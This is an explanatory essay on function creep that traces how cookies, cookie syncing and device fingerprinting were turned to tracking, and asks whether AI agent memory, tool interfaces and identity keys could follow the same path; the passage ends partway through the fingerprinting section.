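# How Cookies, Device Fingerprints, Telemetry and Push Tokens Became Surveillance Tools, and What That Suggests for AI Agent Memory

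## What function creep is, and the parts of an AI agent it might affect

Function creep happens when a system, or the data it holds, is used for purposes beyond the one people accepted it for, without open agreement. Phones and web browsers provide well-known examples. Cookies began as a way for websites to remember a shopping basket. Browsers reported details such as screen size so that pages would fit the device, programs sent crash reports so that developers could fix faults, and push tokens told Apple's and Google's delivery servers which phone should get an alert. Each of these is a primitive, a small technical building block used in many products, and companies or police forces later used each of them to recognise and follow people. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that search, buy or send messages for a user, have their own primitives: a memory, an interface for calling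 outside services, and schemes for proving what the agent is or for whom it acts. Do these face the same pressures that turned the earlier primitives into surveillance tools?

### What counts as function creep

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term function creep and that none had analysed the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". A system's proper activity is what people mean it to do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does, rather than the amount. It is imperceptible when it happens in steps that each look like more of the same, so nobody stops to discuss it. It is therefore contestable, because people who never had that discussion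 can fairly ask for it now.

*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay by Kornweitz for the AI Now Institute, describes a company that installs a system to control who may enter its grounds and later uses it to track attendance. The system already recorded who came in, so using the record for another purpose seems a minor step. But the staff agreed only to access control, not to having their attendance tracked.

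A planned new feature differs from function creep because its maker declares it. In an earlier version of the paper, Koops uses this distinction to separate creep from innovation, arguing that creep causes concern partly because those responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion. OpenAI's additions to ChatGPT were declared. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began testing memory in February 2024, extended it to free and paying users that September, and in April 2025 let the chatbot draw on all of a user's past conversations. Users may well dislike such a large expansion, but OpenAI presented it as a new function, so critics could object to it directly. Function creep would begin if the same stored facts were quietly used for, say, credit scoring.

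Function creep differs from both a data breach and surveillance that was intended from the start. In a breach, an outsider breaks into the company's network and copies the gate records, but the company's own purpose for them stays the same. In function creep, the organisation that holds the data, or one that it lets in, makes the second use. Better security does little to prevent this because the access is usually authorised. When police tap a suspect's phone, people may object, but the tap is still being used for its original purpose, which is listening.

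Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, lets a member state check whether a person has already applied for asylum in another. Kuşkonmaz (2013) examined the most controversial change to it, which gave national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, access to the fingerprints. By 2025 a further reform had extended the system to more groups of people and more types of data, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described the result as a new system for tracking movements. Lawmakers made these changes in public, so "imperceptible" hardly describes the process. It better describes the experience of the asylum seekers, who gave their fingerprints for one purpose and had no part in choosing the next.

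Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that designers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems so that customers can repurpose them, and that calling each new use "creep" falsely implies that somebody had the system under control before. Kornweitz also includes cases in which no second use took place. When the UN's World Food Programme, which registers aid recipients' biometric data, announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The danger was real even though Palantir had no access to personal data. For cookies or push tokens, though, the narrower sense, which requires a second use, is more useful because one can check whether a company or a police force reused the data.

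### Identifiers, parties, defaults and purposes

The number on a supermarket loyalty card is an identifier, a value that lets someone recognise the same person, device or account again. An identifier need not contain a name. Linkability is the ability to tell that two records concern the same person or device. If the supermarket's pharmacy and petrol station both store the card number, anyone who holds both files can link a customer's prescriptions to their petrol purchases. Without the number, they could not link the records unless some other detail, such as a rare combination of purchases, identified the customer.

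The supermarket is the first party, the service that the customer knowingly uses. A firm that runs the supermarket's card scheme and sees every purchase is a third party. Third parties are harder to notice online. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, observed that even when people deal with companies they know, "third parties may be lurking on the sidelines". A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing, as most users do. Nissenbaum thought that online defaults followed "the logic of technical possibility", meaning that somebody collected whatever the network allowed.

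The law addresses function creep through purpose limitation. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". An organisation may therefore reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Under Article 6(4), it must consider any link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, its relationship with the people concerned, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect those people, and safeguards such as encryption. A company that consults its gate records to learn who was in the building during a fire would probably pass this test, but one that sells them to a health insurer would probably fail.

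Data can be reused without passing the test if the person consents, or if the reuse is based on a law that is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security. The regulation also presumes that archiving in the public interest, research and statistics are compatible with the original purpose, provided that safeguards are in place. Kornweitz adds that it is not always clear what makes a purpose incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle because their mandates are broad.

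The rule itself may loosen. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on GDPR amendments, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. During the talks, the Council presidency proposed clarifying that reuse for scientific research needs no additional compatibility test. According to *AI* (2026), a reply from noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, the agreed text would make the processing of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, including what people typed into chats or social media decades ago. This is an opponent's interpretation, and the text keeps a right to object in specific cases. The amendments are also still a proposal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks with the European Parliament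 would begin only once its members had agreed their own position.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics, judges a use of data by the setting in which a person shared it, rather than by the purposes of the organisation that collected it. She developed this idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because older theories of privacy dealt badly with surveillance in public, where cameras and shopper cards record things that nobody was keeping secret. She proposes that the original setting's norms continue to apply to the information, and that a flow which breaks those norms violates privacy whether or not the information was secret.

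Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that the theory of contextual integrity has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what is fitting to reveal. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but has no reason to mention a salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. Nissenbaum later broke each flow into the people involved (the subject, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves. In her example, patients accept a doctor passing their details to a specialist but would be shocked if the doctor sold those details to a marketing company. The two cases differ only in the recipient and the terms.

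This account also explains why Nissenbaum puts little faith in consent notices. A privacy policy that accurately describes every flow of information is too long for anyone to read, and a short one leaves out details that matter. Patients barely understand the surgical consent forms they sign, but they have the safeguards of medical training, licensing, peer oversight and professional codes, while website users have nothing comparable.

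Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to AI agents. Within a week, one person may ask the same agent about a rash, a redundancy and a divorce, and an agent with a memory can keep all three in one store, although each would ordinarily belong to a different setting with its own rules. The theory also relies on entrenched norms, and few have had time to form around agents. Writing about the web, Nissenbaum argued that online life is not a separate realm, so the norms of the older setting carry over. By that reasoning, a question about a rash is a medical matter wherever someone types it. Agent companies may not accept this argument, and the theory provides no way to enforce it.

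### The parts of an agent

A language model turns text into more text. An agent is a model running in a loop: it receives a task, chooses a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or calendar, reads the result, and repeats until it can answer or complete an action. In the simplest design, everything then resets. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do not reset, which it defines by persistence rather than continuous running. These agents keep facts about the user as well as permissions, passwords or access keys, and unfinished commitments, and any of these can shape the next action. Across the 435 works it coded, the survey found more research on accumulating and retrieving this material than on governing it or giving it up. It is meant to map the field, not to cover all of it, but the imbalance matters here because material can be put to a second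 use only if it has been kept.

Agent memory is the information about a user or past work that an agent keeps and reuses after a conversation ends. The model itself retains nothing between requests. Rijo explains that any apparent memory comes from software around the model, which stores notes in files or databases and copies the relevant ones into the text the model reads. A note might record that the user works in euros or has an illness. Agent memory holds the revealing information itself, in plain language and usually attached to an account, whereas a typical tracking cookie holds little more than a number and the revealing information is in a company's records.

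The tool interface defines how an agent calls an outside service. The best-known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A service that supports MCP lists its operations and the inputs each one needs, and the agent sends a request in that form and receives a result. To book a restaurant table, the agent might send a name, a time, the number of guests and, if the form has a field for it, an allergy. The user has spoken only to the agent, but the restaurant's booking service now holds these details, and any company that relayed the request may hold them too. This makes it harder for the user to tell first parties from third parties than it would be in a shop.

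An agent identity scheme lets an AI agent prove to a website what it is or for whom it acts, typically with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. Without such proof, the site's operator cannot easily tell whether a visitor is a person with a browser, a program that copies pages in bulk, or an assistant acting for a customer. A key that belongs to the agent's maker looks the same for millions of users, but a key that belongs to one user's agent and stays the same from site to site is an identifier, and the sites that see it can link their records. Ding and colleagues also warn that a stored credential may grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

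### The thesis and the main doubt

In *PromptPET*, Yang, Iqbal, Figueira and Markopoulou (2026) argue that AI agents "appear to be following the same profiling trajectory as prior platforms". They reason that personalisation through memory depends on continuously profiling the user, and that companies on earlier platforms readily put such profiles to other uses. As signs that this is under way with agents, they cite measurement studies in which third-party services routinely received users' interactions with agents, and agents that have started to include advertising and tracking services. Users can also increasingly move their memories from one application to another, so the profile no longer stays with a single provider.

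They consider agents worse than earlier technologies in one respect. A browser maker has no part in what a user does on a web page unless it misbehaves. An agent, however, cannot work unless its provider receives the user's words in readable form, and it performs better the more the user reveals. Removing identifying details from prompts does not help much. When they did this and ran a profiler on the remaining text, it still recovered an average of 1.93 labels per prompt from a list of interests used by the advertising industry. That figure measures what a provider could infer. For evidence on whether providers do make such inferences and then use them for something else, the paper relies on other researchers' measurements.

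The main doubt is that an analogy is not evidence. Koops places function creep close to the slippery-slope argument, which is persuasive only if there is a reason to expect each step. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen make a related complaint that studies in their field still tend to assume surveillance technology spreads through society by a logic of its own. They contrast this with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who explain creep partly by the creativity of a system's users. If that is right, what happened to cookies depended on what particular people did with them, and other people might use agent memory differently. Kornweitz's position raises a different problem. If every algorithmic system creeps, then predicting that agents will creep is safe but nearly uninformative, since it doesn't specify who will use which data for what.

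These four examples are also a biased sample. Cookies, fingerprints, telemetry and push tokens come to mind because they were put to new uses, and few people write the history of a component that was only used for its original purpose. A fair comparison needs both kinds and needs to find what separated them. Possible factors are persistence, access by others, default collection that the user does not notice, someone who gains from a second use, and the lack of a gatekeeper willing to refuse it. Agents also have a short record. ChatGPT's memory has been generally available only since September 2024, so the absence of a known second use would be weak evidence either way. Stronger evidence would be a documented case in which a company, a court or a police force put agent data to another use, or in which someone with the power to refuse such a use did so.

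## Cookies: from shopping baskets to cross-site tracking

Cookies are the oldest of the four primitives, and their history is unusually well documented. The engineers drafting the first formal cookie standard discussed tracking on public mailing lists in 1996, when as far as they knew it was only a theoretical risk.

### How a cookie works

A web browser fetches pages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). In the protocol's original form, the browser connects to a server, asks for a page, receives it and disconnects. Engineers call HTTP stateless because the server treats each request as if it were the first from that browser. Statelessness made browsers and servers easier to build, and it does no harm while people only read pages. But an online shop cannot show the right basket at the checkout unless its server can tell that the person paying is the one who chose the items.

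Developers had workarounds, none of them good. They could write the basket's contents into each page's address or hide them in a form, but a customer who pressed the Back button would return to an older basket and lose the latest items. A customer could also edit the page address by hand. The server could instead recognise customers by their IP address, the number the network uses to deliver data to a computer, but everyone in an office might share one IP address, and a home user might get a new one with every connection.

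A cookie is a short piece of text that a server gives to a browser, which sends it back on later visits. It travels in the headers, the lines of information at the start of every HTTP message. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025) illustrate this in *Cookies* with a session identifier called SID. The server's reply contains the first line below, and the browser's later requests to that server contain the second.

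```
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
```

The browser does not interpret the text, and only the server's operator knows what it means. Often it is just a number that the server uses to look up its notes about the visitor. The server can attach conditions to a cookie: a Domain attribute names the group of servers that may receive it, a Path attribute limits it to one part of a site, and an Expires attribute sets how long the browser should keep it. Without an expiry date, the browser discards the cookie at the end of the session.

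In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, Kristol and Montulli (1997) follow a whole purchase at an imaginary shop. Each reply from the shop adds a cookie, and each new request from the browser returns all the cookies so far.

| Customer's step | Cookies the browser sends | Cookie the server adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in | None | Customer="WILE_E_COYOTE" |
| Picks an item | Customer | Part_Number="Rocket_Launcher_0001" |
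| Chooses delivery | Customer, Part_Number | Shipping="FedEx" |
| Places the order | Customer, Part_Number, Shipping | None |

Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, wrote the original cookie specification after one of the company's customers asked for a way to keep state. The first public version of Netscape Navigator supported cookies in September 1994. Montulli took the name from "magic cookie", programmers' jargon for a value that programs pass back and forth without reading its contents.

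Cookies solved the problem with IP addresses because the browser returns a cookie whatever the computer's current address. This made the shopping basket reliable, and it also made the cookie a better identifier than the IP address, since each cookie singled out one computer, or one account on a shared computer, for as long as the browser kept it.

### How a cookie links visits to different sites

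A browser returns a cookie only to the server that set it, or to related servers under the same domain name. But a single web page often comes from several servers, so cookies can still link a visit to a news site with a visit to a health site. David Kristol, the Bell Labs engineer who led the work on the cookie standard, explained how with an example like the following.

Someone opens an article on a news site. The page's code tells the browser to fetch an advertising image from another company's server. The browser does so automatically, and the server's reply includes a Set-Cookie header with the value 4471, which the browser saves. The browser's request also contained a Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard) with the article's address. The ad company can now record that browser 4471 opened that article, even though the reader has not clicked on the advertisement and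 may never have heard of the company.

The next day the same person visits a health site that uses the same ad company. The browser again requests an image from the ad server. It already holds a cookie for that server, so it sends 4471 along with the address of the health page. On its own server, the ad company adds this visit to its record for 4471, which already includes the visit to the news site. The two sites have exchanged nothing, and neither has seen the other's cookies. The ad company can link visits in the same way across every site that shows its images.

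The ad company is a third party, so its cookie is called a third-party cookie. The company can use the record without knowing the person's name, either to pick advertisements that match the pages they visited or to limit how often the same advertisement is shown in one browser. If the person later buys something by credit card and the company obtains the details, it can link their name to the whole record, including visits made before the purchase.

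Cross-site tracking required no change to HTTP. Whether a server belongs to a shop or an ad network, it sends a short text and the browser returns it. The only differences are who owns the server and how many sites embed its images, and the reader of a page sees neither. This is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible change.

### Cookie syncing

An ad company with third-party cookies still learns only about visits to sites that carry its own images. Two ad companies could learn more by pooling their records, but each has given the browser a different number, and the browser does not send one company's cookie to the other. Kristol and Montulli intended this separation when they wrote the standard. They accepted cookie sharing between two hosts in one domain, but not between two unrelated domains.

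Companies get round the separation with cookie syncing. Suppose that company A knows a browser as 4471 and company B knows it as K90. When the browser requests an image from A, A's server answers with a redirect, an HTTP instruction to fetch the image from another address. That address belongs to B and contains 4471. The browser follows the redirect and sends B's cookie, K90, with the request. B's server receives both identifiers together and stores them as a pair. After that, A and B can exchange records between their servers, which neither the browser nor its user can observe.

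Advertising exchanges, which auction the ad space on a page while it loads, use such tables so that bidders can recognise the user. The tables also make deleting a cookie less useful. If the user deletes B's cookie but keeps A's, B will issue a new number. At the next sync, B will see that the new number arrived with 4471 and so belongs to the browser it used to call K90.

In 1996 Marc Solomon asked the standards group whether a server could list other servers that should also receive its cookie. Koen Holtman wanted to keep sharing difficult. Benjamin Franz replied that websites had many covert ways to share cookie information, and would use methods that were harder to detect if the standard offered no legitimate and visible one. After a short argument, the group left the restriction in place. Franz was right about what companies would do, but an official method would have helped only if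 ad companies had some reason to prefer being visible.

### The rule against third-party cookies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal membership, and anyone may join the mailing list on which a working group drafts a document. When the group reaches "rough consensus", which need not be unanimous, it passes the document to a committee of senior engineers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). If the IESG approves it, the IETF publishes it as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC), which nobody is obliged to follow.

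When members of a web mailing list began discussing state in April 1995, Netscape's cookies had two rivals. Brian Behlendorf proposed that the browser, rather than the server, choose a session number, which would expire when the user closed the browser. Kristol proposed that the browser return state information only to the server that had sent it, and recommended discarding the information on exit. Under either design, an ad server could still have recognised a browser during a session, but for a more limited time. In December 1995 the HTTP working group set up a sub-group to choose one mechanism, with Kristol in charge and Montulli as a member. The sub-group at first leaned towards Kristol's design but soon adopted Netscape's, because it was already in use and any new mechanism would have had to work alongside it.

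Within weeks, the members were worrying about cookies that arrive with images. Holtman had worked out independently that such cookies could be used for profiling, and he persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would be very troubled by this. In October 1995 the EU had adopted a directive that called for informed consent before anyone collected personal data. The sub-group's members were at best dimly aware of advertising networks, so these did not prompt their concern. DoubleClick, which became one of the best known, incorporated in January 1996 and did not come up in the discussions until June, four months after Holtman's wording entered the draft.

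The February 1996 draft used the term "unverifiable transactions", and Kristol and Montulli kept it in the standard, which the IETF published as RFC 2109 in February 1997. A request is verifiable if the user can review the address before the browser contacts it, for example by resting the mouse pointer on a link. Redirects and requests for embedded images are usually unverifiable. In an unverifiable request, the browser could use cookies only if the server belonged to a domain for which the page the user had chosen was already using a cookie. A browser could offer a setting that lifted this restriction, but the setting had to be off by default. Since the definition covered redirects, a browser that obeyed the rule would also have blocked cookie syncing.

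RFC 2109 also limited how long cookies should last. It described sessions as fairly short and said browsers should let users discard all cookies when the browser closes. If the browser asked whether to keep them, the default answer was to be no.

Paul Grand objected to both defaults in August 1996, before publication, and argued that the rule on unverifiable requests would hurt web commerce. Harald Alvestrand, a member of the IESG, replied that he could not see how being unable to track users would hurt third-party services much. The IESG wanted stricter wording than the working group had agreed on. The draft counted reading a page's source code as a way to check where its requests would go, and the IESG doubted that this was adequate for users. The final text calls reading the source code a "crude review mechanism" and describes a better one, in which the browser shows a button's destination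 when the pointer is over it.

The advertising networks protested once the RFC appeared. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick wrote in March 1997 that turning third-party cookies off by default was "basically equivalent to not allowing them at all", because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Yaron Goland of Microsoft argued that small sites that depended on advertising might fail, making the web less diverse. Others in the group replied that ad networks both choose and deliver advertisements, and that the rule affected only the use of profiles to choose them. That was a fair reply to the fear that the rule would end web advertising, but it did not address Goland's point, since poorly targeted advertisements may earn small sites less. After 69 messages in seven days, the working group's chair, Larry Masinter, called a halt to the discussion.

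By this time RFC 2109 needed revision for a different reason. It had added new items to the Set-Cookie header, and the two main browsers handled unfamiliar items differently. Navigator took the first unfamiliar item as the cookie's name and value, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer took the last. In a test by Holtman, Internet Explorer sent back the cookie's maximum age instead of the cookie. Microsoft had 20 to 30% of the browser market and was gaining, so the group could not ignore the problem. The group eventually put the new items in a separate header, Set-Cookie2.

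Arguments over privacy delayed this repair, and by August 1997 people were repeating the same points. Kristol removed the privacy rules so the group could settle the technical part, then restored them in February 1998. To his surprise, nobody commented. Participants had already said on the mailing list that neither Netscape nor Microsoft would implement the revision, which may be why opponents no longer bothered to object. The IESG then held the document for two years. Its membership had changed, and it now wanted separate guidelines on how cookies should be used, which Keith Moore and Ned Freed wrote. RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000 with the default against third-party cookies intact.

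### Why browsers ignored the rule

Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. Netscape did add an option to refuse them, apparently in response to the debate, so it already had the code the rule required and declined only to change the default. The fault with the headers was serious, but it cannot explain why the rule failed, because a browser can refuse third-party cookies without a new header or any change to the server.

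Kristol's explanation was commercial. Both companies gave their browsers away to win market share, and both sold server software. The customers who bought servers wanted advertising on their sites, and third-party cookies were the easiest way for ad networks to target it. The people being tracked had paid nothing for their browsers. Kristol was inferring other people's motives, and he had co-written the rule they rejected, but his explanation fits their conduct. The browser makers offered more controls as public concern grew, but Microsoft backed away from more extensive controls after releasing them in patches.

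Kristol also blamed delay. When the sub-group first met, Internet Explorer barely existed and there were hardly any advertising networks. The specification was essentially complete seven months later, but procedure took another seven months, and by the time RFC 2109 appeared ad networks were common and some had built their business on profiles. A faster process would have met less organised resistance, but it probably would not have changed the default, because Netscape would have faced the same customers a year later and could have switched the setting back.

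The ad networks complained that the standard had taken them by surprise. Anyone could have joined the mailing list, but the networks did not know that the IETF was writing a cookie standard, and Kristol conceded that the group was perhaps remiss in not telling them. If the networks had taken part from the start, they would probably have fought the rule sooner, and the group might have agreed on a weaker one.

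No public authority enforced the default either. The US Federal Trade Commission held workshops on online privacy in 1996 and 1997, and the advertising industry responded to the threat of regulation with a scheme to regulate itself. By 2001 Congress had several privacy bills before it but had passed none. The Clinton administration controlled federal websites, so it was able to ban cookies from them in June 2000, except where an agency had a compelling need.

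### DoubleClick, Abacus and the missing refusals

Throughout the dispute, advertisers insisted that their profiles were anonymous and that they had no plans to match them with names. Kristol had no evidence to the contrary, and when people asked him around 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violation, he had to say no.

DoubleClick then merged with Abacus Direct, a company that sold marketing databases. In January 2000 news broke that DoubleClick had secretly built profiles of 100,000 internet users and was planning to sell them. The story reached the front pages and led to a federal investigation. It is evidence of a plan rather than a completed sale, but the networks had denied having exactly such a plan. DoubleClick could break the promise of anonymity without a new kind of cookie. A company that holds numbered browsing records can attach names to them by acquiring a file of names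 and finding a point where the two overlap. A user who accepted DoubleClick's cookies a few years earlier could not have known which companies it would later buy.

Most users did nothing to stop such cookies. WebSideStory, a company that measured web traffic, reported in 2001 that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. Kristol pointed out that indifference was only one of several explanations that fit the figure equally well. Users may not have known that cookies existed, or that companies could use them for tracking. They may have trusted companies to look after the information, or assumed that the government would prevent misuse. Some may have given up because the controls were so poor. Refusing all cookies made most shopping sites unusable, and having the browser warn them before each one made some other sites nearly unusable.

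The number doesn't show whether people left the setting alone out of indifference or ignorance. It does support Merriman's 1997 prediction that hardly anyone would change a default. If browsers had shipped with third-party cookies off, nearly all of them would probably have stayed blocked, because few people would have changed that setting either. Both sides in the standards group understood this, so they fought over the default rather than over whether users should have a choice.

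### What the standard says now

Browser makers largely ignored RFC 2965 too. The IETF replaced it in 2011 with RFC 6265, which Bingler and colleagues at Google and Apple have since revised. They name the ability to correlate a person's activity as the main privacy risk of cookies, and acknowledge that RFC 2109 and all its successors warned of it. They also note that less objectionable uses, such as signing in across several sites and detecting fraud, rely on the same ability.

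Most browsers now limit third-party cookies. Some block them altogether, and others keep a separate set for each site the user visits, so the ad server in the earlier example would see one number on the news site and a different one on the health site. Google planned for years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome but then kept them. Bingler and colleagues recommend that each browser adopt a policy "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit", but they neither endorse nor require a particular method, and they think it is too early to declare a consensus.

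Their technical rules do contain a weak default against third-party cookies. A cookie's SameSite attribute controls whether the browser accepts or sends it in requests that come from another site's pages. If the attribute is missing, a browser that follows the draft ignores a cookie that arrives with an embedded image from another site. An ad company can avoid this just by labeling its cookie "SameSite=None" and using an encrypted connection. RFC 2109 let the user decide whether to lift the restriction, but the draft leaves that decision to the company setting the cookie, unless the browser maker has chosen to block such cookies anyway.

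The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 that the committee had approved the draft as a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of an IETF standard. In July 2026 it was still not an RFC, but it had reached the final review, in which authors check the edited text before publication (IETF HTTP Working Group, *IETF126 HTTP Working Group Minutes*). The group is already preparing a successor, which its chair, Mark Nottingham (2025), described as a reorganisation of the same material. The successor, *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), repeats the advice on third-party cookies without strengthening it.

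Mike West, one of the current editors, told the staff preparing the draft for publication that some cookie behaviors are not what the editors would choose today but are "simply what vendors have agreed upon over time". Vendors also determined the default in 1997. Holtman had described the misuse before most of the working group had heard of an ad network. The group then banned it by default, and the IESG backed the ban against the industry's objections. But Netscape and Microsoft decided what their browsers would do, and their paying customers wanted the tracking to continue.

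## Device fingerprinting: from compatibility data to recognising devices

Tracking cookies are stored in people's browsers, and people can delete them. With device fingerprinting, the tracker stores nothing in the browser and instead combines details that the browser reveals anyway, such as its version and the screen size, into a description that few other devices share. When the same description appears on another site, or on the same site after the user has deleted every cookie, the tracker can infer that it is probably seeing the same device.

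### Why browsers describe themselves

Every request from a browser carries a User-Agent header, which names the browser, its version and the operating system. A server can use it to avoid sending a page that an older browser cannot display. Another header lists the user's preferred languages, so a multilingual site can pick one. Once the page arrives, its scripts (small programs that run inside the browser) can read the screen size to fit the layout and the time zone to show local times.

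Most of these jobs need only rough information, but browsers gave exact details. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, traced much of the excess to debugging. Browsers reported the precise build of each plugin, an add-on program such as Flash or Java, so that developers could later work out which build had caused an error. Eckersley thought this was understandable, but that it put developers' convenience ahead of users' privacy.

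Flash and Java also gave any site the complete list of a device's fonts. Eckersley doubted that the full list was of much use, because a script can test for the one font a designer wants without seeing the rest. The plugins did not sort the list, and its order rarely changed on a given machine, so the order also helped to identify the machine.

Browsers have since dropped Flash, and scripts now find fonts by measuring text. The script lays out a word in the font it is looking for and names a substitute in case the device lacks it. If the word has the same dimensions as it does in the substitute, the font is probably missing. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, tested 66 fonts this way. They tried each against three substitutes, because some fonts, such as Tinos and Times New Roman, have the same dimensions. Almost any feature that a script can query may add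 to the description of a device. The Battery Status API, for example, reported how much charge a device had left.

### Canvas fingerprinting

A canvas is a blank area of a web page on which a script can draw. Developers use it for games, charts and photo editors. Browsers hand much of the drawing to the operating system and the graphics chip, which is faster, saves battery power and makes text look the way it does elsewhere on the user's screen. As a result, the same drawing comes out slightly differently on different machines. Scripts can detect the differences because they can read the image back from the canvas, as a photo editor must do to save a picture. Canvas fingerprinting uses these differences to help recognise a device.

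1. The script creates a canvas, which need not appear on the screen.
2. It draws a fixed line of text there, often with some coloured shapes or an emoji. Every visitor's browser receives the same instructions.
3. The device turns the letters and shapes into pixels. Its fonts, operating system, graphics chip and driver all affect how it smooths the edges, so some pixels differ from those on another machine.
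4. The script calls a function named toDataURL, which returns the finished picture as a long string of text.
5. The script puts that string through a hash function, which condenses it to a short value. One different pixel produces a completely different value.
6. The script sends the value to the tracker's server, which looks for it among earlier records.

Mowery and Shacham introduced the method in *Pixel Perfect* (2012). They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to open a page that drew short sentences and one three-dimensional scene. Their 294 results contained 116 different fingerprints, even though the participants' browsers and operating systems varied little. Repeated tests on the same machine matched to the pixel. Each test took a fraction of a second and was invisible to the user.

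As with cookies, engineers had foreseen the problem. In 2010 members of the mailing list for WebGL, the standard for 3D graphics in browsers, debated whether scripts should be able to read the name of the graphics chip. Steve Baker argued that hiding the name would achieve little, because he could write code that identified most hardware by its behaviour. Benoit Jacob suggested drawing on a canvas and reading the result, as Mowery and Shacham later did. Chrome, Firefox and Opera did hide the name, but the drawings still differed from device to device.

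### Measuring identifying information in bits

Researchers measure in bits how much a trait helps to identify a device. A trait shared by a fraction p of devices carries −log₂ p bits of identifying information, so a trait that half of all devices share carries one bit. Each further bit halves the number of devices that could match.

| Trait | Share of devices that have it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1 in 8 | 3 |
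| Screen size | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| Exact browser version | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| All three, if independent | 1 in 262,144 | 18 |

These figures are close to the averages Eckersley measured for the same traits in 2010. None of the three traits would identify anyone alone, but on a site with 100,000 visitors, probably only one browser has all three. Among the world's eight billion people, about 30,000 would still match. Singling out one of them takes about 33 bits, since 2 to the power of 33 is roughly 8.6 billion. A tracker rarely needs that many. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits would nearly always be enough to recognise a browser if the site also knew its IP address, or even just the network it was using. The site could then link a new cookie to the one the user had deleted.

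Adding the bits is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the likelihood of another. The shares of independent traits multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose that 1 device in 32 has French as its first language (5 bits) and 1 in 16 is on Paris time (4 bits). Adding the bits gives 9, or 1 device in 512. But if half of the French-language devices are on Paris time, the time zone adds only 1 bit, and the total is 6 bits, or 1 device in 64.

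When readings depend on each other, a combination can also be more revealing than the individual readings added together. In 2010 a browser that listed Flash among its plugins would normally return a list of fonts through Flash. One that listed Flash but returned no fonts was probably running a Flash blocker, a privacy tool, and this unusual combination made it stand out.

The canvas test by Mowery and Shacham yielded 5.73 bits. A developer closed a report about canvas fingerprinting in the bug tracker of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, on the grounds that about 5 bits was "more or less meaningless" for tracking individual users. That is true of 5 bits alone, but Mowery and Shacham expected their test to be independent of the usual traits because it measured the graphics chip and its driver. Adding 5 independent bits to the 18 in the example would narrow the match from 1 device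 in 262,144 to 1 in about 8.4 million.

### How many browsers are unique

Eckersley collected his data through Panopticlick, a website that showed visitors how distinctive their browsers were. Between 27 January and 15 February 2010 it recorded eight measurements from each of 470,161 browsers. Of these, 83.6% had a fingerprint unique within the sample, as did 94.2% of those with Flash or Java. The average fingerprint carried at least 18.1 bits of identifying information. The separate averages for the eight measurements add up to more, almost 56 bits, partly because the traits overlap and partly because no fingerprint can measure more than 18.8 bits in a sample of that size.

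Fingerprints changed often. Among people who came back to the site, 37.4% had a different fingerprint at some point, though many were probably experimenting with their settings. Eckersley tested whether a simple program could match the new fingerprint to the old one. The program looked for earlier fingerprints that agreed on seven of the eight measurements, and guessed only if it found exactly one. It was right in 65% of cases, wrong in 0.56%, and made no guess in the rest. Fingerprints are therefore less stable than cookies but harder for users to reset.

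Gómez-Boix and colleagues found a much lower share of unique fingerprints, 33.6%. They collected 2,067,942 fingerprints over six months to June 2017, using a script on the weather and political news pages of one of France's 15 most popular websites. The unique share was 35.7% for desktop and laptop computers and 18.5% for mobile devices, which vary less because millions of people buy the same few models. The table compares the average bits per trait in the two studies.

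| Trait | Panopticlick, 2010 | French site, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Fonts | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| User-Agent header | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Screen size | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Time zone | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Canvas | Not measured | 8.5 |

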